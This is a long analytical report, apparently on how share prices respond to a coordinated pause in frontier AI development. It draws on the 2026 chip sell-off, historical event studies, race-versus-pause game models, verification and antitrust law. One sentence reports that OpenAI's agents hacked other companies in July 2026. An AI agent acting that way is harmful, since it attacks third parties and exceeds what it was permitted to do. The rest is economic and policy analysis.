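The chip index fell from about 11,820 on Friday 11 September to roughly 11,130 on Monday 14 September. Figures in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) imply that it was above 12,500 by 9 October. It then lost more than 11% in a week, ending almost exactly where it had closed on 14 September.

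Reports on the October fall blamed inflation and borrowing costs. CoreWeave's shares fell 16% on 14 October alone, according to *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout* by Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan, and the yield on one of its bonds had risen from 9.6% in June to 15%. Investors evidently had larger worries that autumn than the labs' call for restraint, though a slowdown could make those worries worse.

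Prices may have recovered partly because investors stopped expecting a slowdown once Trump had rejected it. But he had already made his position known before Monday's trading, and two weeks of other news also affected prices. Analysts therefore cannot attribute all of the rebound to Trump or all of the fall to Amodei.

### Earlier appeals in June and July

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, with checks that labs were complying. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of their petition and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

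Neither Anthropic's appeal nor the July petition seems to have hurt investors as much as September's appeal did. Mint describes SoftBank's fall on 14 September as its steepest one-day fall since late June, so the July petition can't have caused a larger one. SoftBank's big fall in June came three weeks after Anthropic's appeal and the day after the report about OpenAI's listing. Anthropic had no listed shares, but informal estimates of its value roughly doubled between the spring and mid-August. Strong growth could have hidden some damage from both appeals.

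In June the proposal came from one lab, which asked only for the option of a pause. The employees who signed in July didn't control their companies' budgets. In September the chief executives of three competing labs agreed in public that progress was too fast, which probably made an agreement seem more likely. But OpenAI postponed its listing the same weekend, so the market's larger reaction in September doesn't prove that investors cared more about who was asking.

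### What a 4% fall implies about a real pause

Investors on 14 September were pricing only a chance of a coordinated slowdown. If Δp is the increase in that chance and L is the loss of value if the slowdown happens, then approximately

fall in price = Δp × L

Suppose the calls for a slowdown caused all of AMD's 4% fall. If they raised the perceived chance of a real slowdown by 10 percentage points, investors expected one to reduce AMD's value by 40%, but if they raised it by 40 points, the expected loss was only 10%. The table applies the same calculation to the Anthropic contract and to Alphabet's morning gain of about 2%.

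| Rise in the perceived chance | AMD | Anthropic contract | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −40% | −28% | +20% |
| 20 points | −20% | −14% | +10% |
| 40 points | −10% | −7% | +5% |

The bottom row looks most like the earlier examples, in which a six-month shared delay lowered a lab's value by 5.5% and a chip maker's by 10.2% if the labs also cancelled some orders. But a rise of 40 points seems far too large when the president, the Chinese government and several prominent analysts thought a slowdown undesirable or unlikely.

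A rise of 10 points is easier to believe, but it implies that investors feared something much worse than a six-month delay. In the earlier growth formula, a 40% loss corresponds to long-run growth falling from 8% a year to about 5.3%. Some investors may have feared such a fall if they thought regulators would make the slowdown permanent.

Other causes probably account for part of the fall, so the implied losses are probably smaller. If only half of AMD's 4% fall came from the calls for a slowdown, a 10-point rise in the perceived chance of one implies that a slowdown would cut AMD's value by 20%, and a 40-point rise implies a 5% cut. An analyst could narrow this range with a separate measure of that rise, such as betting odds on whether Congress will limit AI training by a given date. Without one, the share price is consistent with either a mild slowdown that investors thought fairly likely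 or a ruinous one that they thought unlikely.

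## How share prices responded to single-company and industry-wide restraint in other industries

AI labs have paused too rarely to calculate a useful average of how share prices respond. In other industries, companies have delayed products, recalled them or gone bankrupt hundreds of times, and governments have occasionally restrained every competitor at once. Few of these companies held back by choice, so some cases resemble an AI pause more closely than others.

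### Companies that were late with a product

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that missed a promised launch date for a new product. After adjusting for general market movements, news of the delay lowered their market value by an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars.

*Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2007) examined 324 delay announcements from 1989 to 1997, a later period than the 1984 to 1991 it gives for the earlier study. Both papers measured returns over the day of the announcement and the day before. Chen and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −11.40%. The median was −4.06%, so a minority of very large losses pulled the average down. The drug company Centocor, for example, lost 41% in a day in 1992 after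 American regulators said they didn't have enough data to approve its main product.

Lost time probably explains only part of even the median fall. Only 73 of the 324 announcements gave an expected length, and the median was three months. If all of a company's profits slipped by three months, their present value would fall by 2.8% at the 12% discount rate used earlier, and many of these delays affected only one of the company's products. Some of the delays without a stated length may have been much longer, but investors probably also thought less of a company that had missed its own deadline.

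Most of these delays were failures, so they are a poor comparison for a pause that a lab chooses. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, lists overambitious technology and quality problems among the causes, but adds that companies sometimes delay on purpose, for instance to protect sales of an existing product. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it had not promised customers a particular release date.

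The studies are a better guide to what could happen if investors didn't believe a lab's safety explanation. A 4% or 5% fall in share price would then be fairly ordinary.

Business results also tend to suffer after a delay. Hendricks and Singhal (2008), in *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, followed 450 companies and found that the median return on assets fell by 2.7% to 3.4% over three years, depending on the method. Companies with deeper problems are more likely to be late, so the delays may not have caused the whole decline.

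Frontier labs share some features with the companies that suffered most. Singhal said in a Georgia Tech news release that software and hardware companies are especially exposed because their products age quickly and competition is intense. Hendricks and Singhal also found that larger, more diversified companies lost less, which suggests that Alphabet's shareholders would lose less from a delay at Google's AI lab than Anthropic's shareholders would from a delay at Anthropic.

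There was also some evidence that investors reacted less harshly to companies that estimated how long the delay would last. Anthropic gave a minimum of six weeks but no firm end date, so its announcement only partly reassured investors about the length of the delay.

Anthropic may extend its delay in January. Mitchell found that Boeing lost more market value from its first delay to the 787 Dreamliner, in 2007, than from a further delay in 2009. Investors may have expected more trouble by then, and a second delay at Anthropic could likewise surprise them less. But one aircraft is weak evidence, and an extension could also make investors doubt that the first delay was really about safety.

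Boeing's suppliers also lost value, including those that made nothing for the Dreamliner. A delay at one AI lab would probably hurt chip makers less, because rival labs can use the spare chips, while a part designed for a Boeing aircraft may have no other buyer.

### When rivals gain and when they share the blame

A delay at one company can help its rivals by sending them customers. When AMD announced in 1995 that its K5 processor, meant to compete with Intel's Pentium, would be late, Intel's shares rose about 3%. But a delay can also hurt rivals if it reveals a problem they share. After Centocor's announcement, shares in three other biotechnology companies fell, possibly because investors thought regulators would be equally strict with them.

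Chen and colleagues found that the second effect was slightly stronger on average. Rivals lost 0.28% over the two days. They also collected average two-day returns for rivals from studies of other kinds of news:

| News about one company | Average abnormal return of its rivals |
|---|---|
| It delays a new product | −0.28% |
| It introduces a new product | −0.15% |
| It announces research spending | −0.16% |
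| It goes bankrupt | −0.35% |
| It sells new shares | −0.64% |
| It becomes a takeover target | +0.35% |

Rivals' share prices fall slightly both when a company launches a product and when it delays one. A launch may take customers from rivals, while investors may see a delay as a sign that the whole industry will grow more slowly than they had hoped.

These effects would all be too small to detect from a single AI announcement. If a rival's share price typically moves 2% a day, an analyst would need about 400 independent announcements to distinguish an average two-day effect of 0.28% from chance. Alphabet rose 7.35% on the day of Anthropic's announcement, so an analyst could not have isolated a gain or loss of a fraction of a percent caused by the delay.

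The percentage losses were small, but at 1989 prices the delaying company lost an average of $122 million and its rivals together lost $179 million.

The average also hides differences between industries. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' estimates to four comparisons, all else equal.

| Comparison | Difference in rivals' return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Industry sales grow 20 points a year faster | +0.31 |
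| The delaying company has less free cash flow than its typical rival | +0.47 |
| The industry has two equal competitors instead of five | −0.35 |
| The correlation between the companies' share returns is 0.3 higher | −0.52 |

Rapid growth should help the rivals of any lab that pauses, since new customers aren't yet loyal to a supplier. The cash flow result suggests that rivals would gain more from a pause at OpenAI, which is losing billions of dollars a quarter, than from one at a richer company. But AI shares tend to move together, which makes it more likely that rivals' shares would fall too. These and the other factors in the analysis explain only about 8% of the variation in rivals' returns, too little to predict how Alphabet's shares would respond to a particular pause.

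Bankruptcy is a more extreme way of falling behind. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that when a company announced bankruptcy, its competitors lost 1% of their value on average. They lost more in industries with a lot of debt and in industries where share prices usually moved together. In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained value. When only a few companies remain and they have money to expand, they can take over the failed company's customers.

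Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found a similar contrast between airlines, whose shares rose when a competitor went bankrupt, and railroads, whose shares fell. A likely reason is that a passenger can often choose another airline on the same route, but a factory beside one railroad's tracks can't easily use a railroad somewhere else.

AI customers are more like airline passengers, because many can switch models without changing their cloud provider. There are also few frontier labs. Both facts suggest that rivals would gain, at least those with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet. Companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres look more like the indebted industries in which one company's failure hurt all the others.

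In the two studies, however, having fewer competitors helped rivals after a bankruptcy but seems to have hurt them after a delay. A bankrupt company may leave the market for good, which helps the survivors most when there are few of them. A delayed product usually still arrives, so rivals gain only if customers switch quickly. A pause is closer to a delay, and the paused lab's models stay on sale throughout.

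### Recalls and accidents

A product recall is a closer parallel to a lab withdrawing a dangerous model. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (Jindal and Slotegraaf, 2023) lists four recall studies in which the recalling company's shares fell by an average of 0.36% to 0.69%. The bankruptcies it lists lowered share prices by more than 20%. But most recalls affect one product among many, while a frontier lab may depend on one or two models for much of its revenue.

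Studies disagree about whether product recalls hurt the recalling company's rivals. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that recalls of drugs and cars tended to hurt competitors too. But Chen and colleagues cite Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda's 2002 study of drug withdrawals as evidence that investors may learn nothing about the rest of the industry from such news. Rivals presumably suffer more when their own products could have the same defect. Frontier labs train similar models with similar methods, so a flaw that forced one lab to withdraw a model would give investors reason to worry about the others.

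Even a terrible accident may not lower rivals' share prices for long. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Kalra, Henderson and Raines found in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* that other chemical producers' shares fell only slightly and that later gains fully offset the losses.

### Launches of AI models

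Event studies of AI have tended to measure how a new model affects other companies, because most frontier labs were private until recently. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies' share prices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shares did better at companies where such a model could affect more of the employees' work. This supports the idea that a pause would hurt companies that use AI, but OpenAI had no listed shares, so the study could not use share prices to measure what the launch was worth to the lab itself.

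The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, as investors worried that cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips. The usual two-day window around the release would not have included this fall. Share prices could respond to a pause with a similar lag, particularly if investors don't realize its importance until a rival releases something better.

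### One company's accident and everybody's packaging

In autumn 1982, someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, and seven people in the Chicago area died. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) estimates that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. The government then imposed strict packaging rules on all makers of non-prescription drugs.

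The loss looks too large to reflect Tylenol alone. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) put the brand at 7% of the company's sales and 15% to 20% of its profits. Executives had expected Tylenol's share of the painkiller market to grow from 35% to more than half by 1986, so investors may have valued the brand at more than a fifth of the company. They may also have feared lawsuits or damage to other Johnson & Johnson products.

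Fortune reported a smaller fall in the share price, about seven points (15%) from just over 46. The two figures measure different things. American shares were rising strongly that autumn, so a share that held its price was falling behind the market.

Johnson & Johnson unveiled sealed packaging for Tylenol 43 days after the first deaths, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), and planned to have the product back in stores a few weeks later. Tylenol's market share had dropped from 37% to 7%, but was back to 30% a year later.

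Other drug companies also suffered significant losses, but Dowdell and colleagues found that these didn't occur around the time of the poisonings. The timing is consistent with investors first treating the deaths as Johnson & Johnson's problem and only later worrying about the cost of regulation for the whole industry. The later losses are harder to attribute to one cause because other news affected drug companies in those months.

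An AI accident could follow the same course. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, and calls for rules on all labs continued for months. An analyst who looked at rivals' shares only in July would miss any losses caused by the later calls. Rivals would also have reason to want the first lab to prevent the accident, even if they could win some of its customers afterwards.

Tylenol's recovery is less encouraging for a lab that withdraws an AI model, because a better model may replace it in the meantime, whereas a painkiller is just as useful after two months off the shelves. Packaging rules added a cost to each bottle but didn't stop companies from selling the product or developing new ones. A rule that forced every lab to wait could cost much more.

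### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

From 2 January 1971, a federal law banned cigarette advertisements from American television and radio. Congress passed it after decades of growing evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*. The ban is one of the best-known cases in which a restriction on all competitors may have made them richer.

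Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, concluded from share prices that the advertising ban had benefited the cigarette companies. The explanation resembles the earlier example of two labs that each spend $20 billion to take customers from the other. If advertising mostly persuades smokers to change brands, each company has to advertise because the others do. When a law stops them all, they save the money and keep their customers. The political scientist Gideon Doron argued in 1979 that the industry had used regulation in this way for its own purposes.

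Sales data offer some support for this account. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but that it had increased competition between companies before the ban. Sales rose after the ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) reports that smokers also became more likely to stay with their usual brand, which would have made it harder for a new company to win customers. But the same study found that smokers had become more sensitive to price, so some of the benefit may have gone to them.

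The share-price evidence on the cigarette advertising ban is disputed. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, retested the ban's effect and got results that conflicted with an earlier study's, apparently Mitchell and Mulherin's. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, examined five cigarette companies on 23 dates between 1964 and 1971 and found significant abnormal returns. With so many dates, researchers can easily disagree about when investors learned that a ban was likely. Because the news affected all five companies at once, their five share prices on a given day provide little more evidence than one would.

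Wooster and Gallet also found that the effects depended on how much of a company's advertising budget went to television and radio. If companies gained because advertising cost them less, the heaviest broadcast advertisers should have gained most, unless they also relied most on broadcasting to keep their customers.

The saving may not have lasted, either. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* found that advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years, as companies moved their money into print. If a ban saves a company $40 million in the first year and the saving shrinks by $8 million each year until it disappears, the saving is worth $93 million at a 12% discount rate, compared with $333 million if it stayed at $40 million a year forever.

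Labs might shift their spending too. If a rule stopped large training runs, they could compete by running more small experiments, spending more on each answer their models give or cutting prices. Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going during its own delay. The more labs spent on competing in these ways, the less a shared pause would save them.

The ban also ended most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been running alongside the advertisements, which had hurt the cigarette companies. Any rise in the companies' value may therefore have come partly from less bad publicity. A pause for safety, by contrast, would probably draw more attention to AI's dangers.

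In the 1950s, cigarette companies drew attention to the dangers of smoking by advertising their own brands as less harmful than others. Scheraga and Calfee (1996), in *The industry effects of information and regulation*, found that cigarette shares recovered after this "fear advertising" stopped and regulators banned claims about tar and nicotine, though large companies benefited more than small ones. AI labs that compete by presenting themselves as the safe choice could likewise damage the whole industry's reputation. Avoiding such claims would protect their share prices only by keeping customers less informed.

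The most important difference between cigarette advertising and AI research is that a cigarette company that stopped advertising could still sell the same product to the same smokers, whereas labs that stopped improving their models would give up some of the growth that better models bring. The cigarette advertising ban is therefore a better guide to an agreement not to spend billions on nearly identical models than to a halt in progress.

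### A threat to a whole industry's profits

Investors in American drug companies faced a different kind of restraint in the early 1990s, when Bill Clinton proposed to reform health care and control its cost. Congress never passed the plan, but Ellison and Mullin found in *Gradual Incorporation of Information* that drug shares fell 52.3% relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993, a fall they associate with the reform.

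The formula used earlier for the September sell-off, in which the fall in price equals the rise in the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause, also applies here. Because a share can't lose more than 100% of its value, the perceived chance of the reform must have risen by at least 52 percentage points if the reform explained the whole fall. If the reform would have cost the companies 70% of their value, the chance must have risen by about 75 points. Investors may have been that sure. They may also have expected insurers to push down drug prices whatever Congress did, in which case the plan explains less of the fall.

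Most of the decline was gradual, so an event study of any single day would have measured only a small fraction of it. The same could happen with a law to slow AI, which would take months to move through Congress. AI shares recovered within two weeks of the September sell-off, but they might behave differently if a bill kept gaining support.

Drug price controls and an AI pause would also affect customers differently. Ellison and Mullin think much of what drug company shareholders lost may have been an expected transfer to patients and insurers, who would pay less for the same medicines. If a pause delays a useful model, the labs lose sales and customers lose the use of the model, so customers may join shareholders in opposing the pause.

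## Whether investors would believe that an agreed pause will hold

An agreement to pause protects a lab's value only while its rivals keep to it. In the earlier examples, a six-month pause by every lab lowered a lab's value by 5.5%, and a lone pause could lower it by 20%. If a rival secretly carries on training, a lab that keeps its word is in effect pausing alone. If q is the chance of that,

expected loss = (1 − q) × 5.5% + q × 20%

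If the chance of secret defection is 30%, the expected loss is about 10%. Investors who thought the risk was that high would lower the share price by the extra 4% or so when the labs signed, before anyone had cheated.

The risk of cheating grows with the number of labs that sign. If each of four rivals has an independent 10% chance of cheating, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

Most of the honest lab's loss comes from cheating that goes undetected. If the 20% loss builds up evenly over six months, a lab that discovered the cheating after one month and resumed training at once would lose about 3.3%, which is less than it would lose by completing the pause with everyone else. Quick detection would therefore remove most of the financial risk of trusting a rival, but the pause would be over and most of its safety benefit lost.

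### When a lab would rather stop

A lab's temptation to break an agreed pause depends on what it would gain. Suppose two equal labs can each race or pause for six months. A lab that races while the other pauses gains 10% in value. But if either lab races, both face the risk of a disaster, which a joint pause would remove. The table shows the change in Lab A's value when that risk costs each lab 3%, 10% or 20%.

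| Lab A | Lab B | Risk costs 3% | Risk costs 10% | Risk costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | −5.5% | −5.5% | −5.5% |
| Races | Pauses | +7% | 0% | −10% |
| Pauses | Races | −23% | −30% | −40% |
| Races | Races | −3% | −10% | −20% |

When the risk costs 3%, both labs do better by racing than by pausing together, so their shareholders have no reason to want an agreement. In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author calls this case "Deadlock".

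At 10%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Investors should therefore expect an agreed pause to fail unless someone can detect and punish cheating.

At 20%, Lab A prefers to pause if Lab B pauses and to race if Lab B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and that both players prefer the one in which they cooperate. Each lab will therefore pause if it is confident enough that the other will too.

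With these numbers, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk lowers a lab's value by between 5.5% and 15.5%, and a stag hunt above that. For a lab with steady profits and a 12% discount rate, that range corresponds to a yearly chance of ruin between about 0.7% and 2.2%, if the pause would remove the danger for good. The 2% used in earlier examples is near the top of that range. If a pause removed only part of the danger, the chance of ruin would have to be higher before the labs preferred to stop together.

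A lab's executives may also fear deaths and other harms that barely affect its share price. They could see a stag hunt where their shareholders see a prisoner's dilemma. An investor predicting whether OpenAI would cheat therefore has to consider what Sam Altman fears as well as what OpenAI's shareholders would gain.

### A model of two countries racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice facing two countries. Most of the team works at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

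Each of the two countries either races or pauses. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 1 − W, so W is how much more it values winning than losing. C is the harm from a catastrophe. P is a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and its chance is higher than P if it races while the other pauses.

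The model also includes uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. At the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, a country prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ 5.2 × W × (1 − P) − 1

and prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ 19.7 × W × (1 − P) − 1

The model produces four possible "worlds". The last column applies these conditions to two evenly matched countries when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

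| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, C |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Needs a clear leader |

In the last case, the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speeds and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races regardless, which should worry anyone relying on a leading lab's restraint.

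A pause looks less likely to hold if the players are companies. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so a catastrophe is no worse for them than ending up with a worthless lab, which makes C zero. Two evenly matched labs would then keep to a joint pause only if W were below about 0.39, meaning the loser would still get more than about 61% as much as the winner.

Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, so neither side can respond when the other cheats. Real labs would see at least some of what their rivals did and could respond.

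### How the threat of a race could hold a pause together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. It models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety improves at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means that both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

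A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on how those rates compare with the yearly risk of disaster from racing:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either pacing or racing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race isn't.

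When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth without that relief, so a lone slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is larger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. With the same numbers, two tied firms that slow down together would each get 0.4.

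Neither firm needs a contract to keep pacing, because each expects the other to start racing if it stops. But a firm can respond only to progress it can see, and labs use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this progress stays hidden, the more a firm can gain by breaking away.

Their formula can show when a pause becomes too long. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.95 a year, so a rival's progress cancels nearly all the benefit of a lab's own. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, the discount rate is 12%, and the risk of disaster stays constant once models get ahead of safety.

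| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest that progress can stay hidden before pacing fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | Pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 3% | About 40 days |
| 5% | About 6 months |
| 10% | About 16 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the labs do. Still, it suggests that outside evaluators could be worth a lot to investors, because a warning that comes a few months earlier could determine whether a pause holds.

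Fudenberg and Koh also find that impatience makes labs more inclined to race when the danger grows as models get further ahead of safety. A lab that is running out of money has good reason to be impatient. Investors should therefore trust a promise to pause from loss-making OpenAI less than the same promise from Google.

### Labs outside the agreement

Under Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with each other, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

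An agreement among American labs alone would become less believable over time. In the first month, the labs would have little to fear from Chinese developers. After nine months, one of them might conclude that it had to resume to avoid being overtaken, so investors could expect the agreement to collapse even if they trusted every lab that signed it.

Developers of open models are particularly hard to include in an agreed pause. *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a developer can't restrict access to a model it has already published. It therefore proposes that participating labs not publish the weights of frontier models at all. Meta, which released an open model in August and opposes a coordinated slowdown, would have to give up part of its strategy to join.

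New competitors could also weaken an agreement. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago describes a model in which each firm devotes more of its resources to speed as more firms enter the race. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players. An agreement would last longer if it automatically covered any developer that reached the frontier, but only a government could impose that on a company that hadn't signed.

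### Why training is harder to watch than missiles

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos because silos are large, stay in one place and have only one purpose. A satellite can find a data centre too, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Missile tests are also visible from a distance, while a lab can test a model without outsiders noticing. A spy or a careless employee can copy a finished model, so counting data centres wouldn't show who had one.

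Evaluators embedded in a lab can see much more than satellite images show. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to pace development. An evaluator with access to the lab's computing records could compare the capacity the lab pays for with the work it has logged. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, so the lab would struggle to hide it among ordinary jobs.

Showing that a lab isn't training anything forbidden takes more access than confirming that it delayed one run. The evaluator would need records from every cluster the lab owns or rents. According to thezvi, labs are not giving evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An agreement to pause would make labs more reluctant, since each would worry about its secrets reaching the others through a shared evaluator.

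Smaller projects are easier to disguise. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge this, but it doesn't say that anyone checks which jobs used the new model. A shared pause with the same exemption would raise the same doubt about every lab.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that, as further protections, labs could set up whistleblower programmes or give an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for detecting large training runs, because a lab could hardly carry one out without many employees knowing.

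Investors' confidence in a pause would also depend on the type of limit. A law could restrict how much computing power labs use to improve AI, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second approach, while Lifland favours the first. Investors would probably find a limit on computing power easier to believe, because an evaluator can measure computing power more objectively than the adequacy of a safeguard. But labs could still make progress under such a limit by finding more efficient methods.

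### Who decides when the pause ends

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, which favoured having the option of a pause, says that a credible pause must specify what would start it, what would end it and who would decide. A fixed end date is the simplest way to settle when it ends, but it weakens the threat that rivals will resume training if one lab cheats. A lab that starts training early, in the last few weeks of a six-month pause, risks little because its rivals are about to resume anyway. If investors expect cheating in the sixth month, the other labs have less reason to keep to the pause in the fifth month.

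Alaga and Schuett propose a pause that begins when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer would stop work on that model and similar ones, and other developers would then stop work on similar models too. The developers would investigate the danger and resume work once they met agreed safety thresholds.

If one lab's report of a problem required its rivals to stop as well, labs would be less reluctant to report problems. But the labs might not resume together. If a lab with a three-month lead passed the tests three months after its closest rival, its lead would disappear. That might be a fair reward for the rival's better safety work, but investors in the leading lab would need to allow for that possibility from the start. Making everyone wait for the slowest lab would preserve the leader's position but give a lagging lab a reason to delay.

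Alaga and Schuett also propose that developers restrict access to similar models already on sale. None of Anthropic's recent delays required that, and the 5.5% loss in the earlier example was calculated for profits that are delayed by six months but not lost. If a lab had to withdraw its main product, customers might leave for good, and its shares could fall much further.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

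Investors may doubt that an agreed pause will hold because it could be illegal under American antitrust law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its justification. They could see a promise by several labs to stop developing and releasing models as an agreement of this kind.

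Even if a court did weigh the benefits, a safety purpose might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the labs. But the labs could spend years in litigation before a court decided.

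A pause that raised profits would look especially suspicious. Investors might like the earlier example, in which two labs each save $20 billion by not trying to outspend each other, but antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of bargain.

Antitrust law also allows successful plaintiffs to recover three times their losses. If a pause let a lab overcharge its customers by $5 billion, the damages would be $15 billion, or about 1.3% of the value of a $1.2 trillion lab. Investors might accept that risk. The greater problem is that lawyers would want to remove the notifications, checks and penalties that make cheating less likely, because, as Felstead points out, those features also help prove that an agreement exists.

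The four versions of Alaga and Schuett's proposal carry different legal risks. An exemption from antitrust law is a further option.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Who must pause | What happens to a lab that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure | Low | Nobody | Criticism, and rivals may resume |
| Labs sign an agreement with each other | High | Labs that sign | Courts may refuse to enforce the agreement |
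| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still real | Labs that sign | The auditor can report it |
| Labs sign an agreement under an exemption | Low, within the exemption's limits | Labs that sign | Other labs may be able to sue |
| A law requires a pause | Largely removed | Every lab the law covers | Whatever penalties the law sets |

If the labs use a shared auditor, they make no direct promises to one another, so the arrangement is easier to defend in court than a signed agreement. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement anyway.

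An antitrust waiver would need to come from Congress to give much reassurance. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could. A waiver also wouldn't make a reluctant lab join. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead thinks it would help if they said when a pause would get a full hearing. He opposes a general exemption for AI labs, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

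A law would solve more of the problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its rivals. It would also cover American labs that had refused to sign. Investors would still have to judge whether the government would enforce it, whether a later Congress would weaken it, and how quickly foreign labs were catching up. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

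### What the labs have promised so far

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or stop for a while if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, and it lets Anthropic judge whether enough rivals have joined. The standard is also demanding, because Anthropic wants labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

More companies joined the White House accord of 29 September, but its commitments are weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a lab to slow down, and the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It could still make a later pause easier to verify if the auditors got access to training records.

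Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* contrasts this with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

Lifland estimates how much each measure would delay two milestones if the rule applied to every small improvement in the models:

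| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

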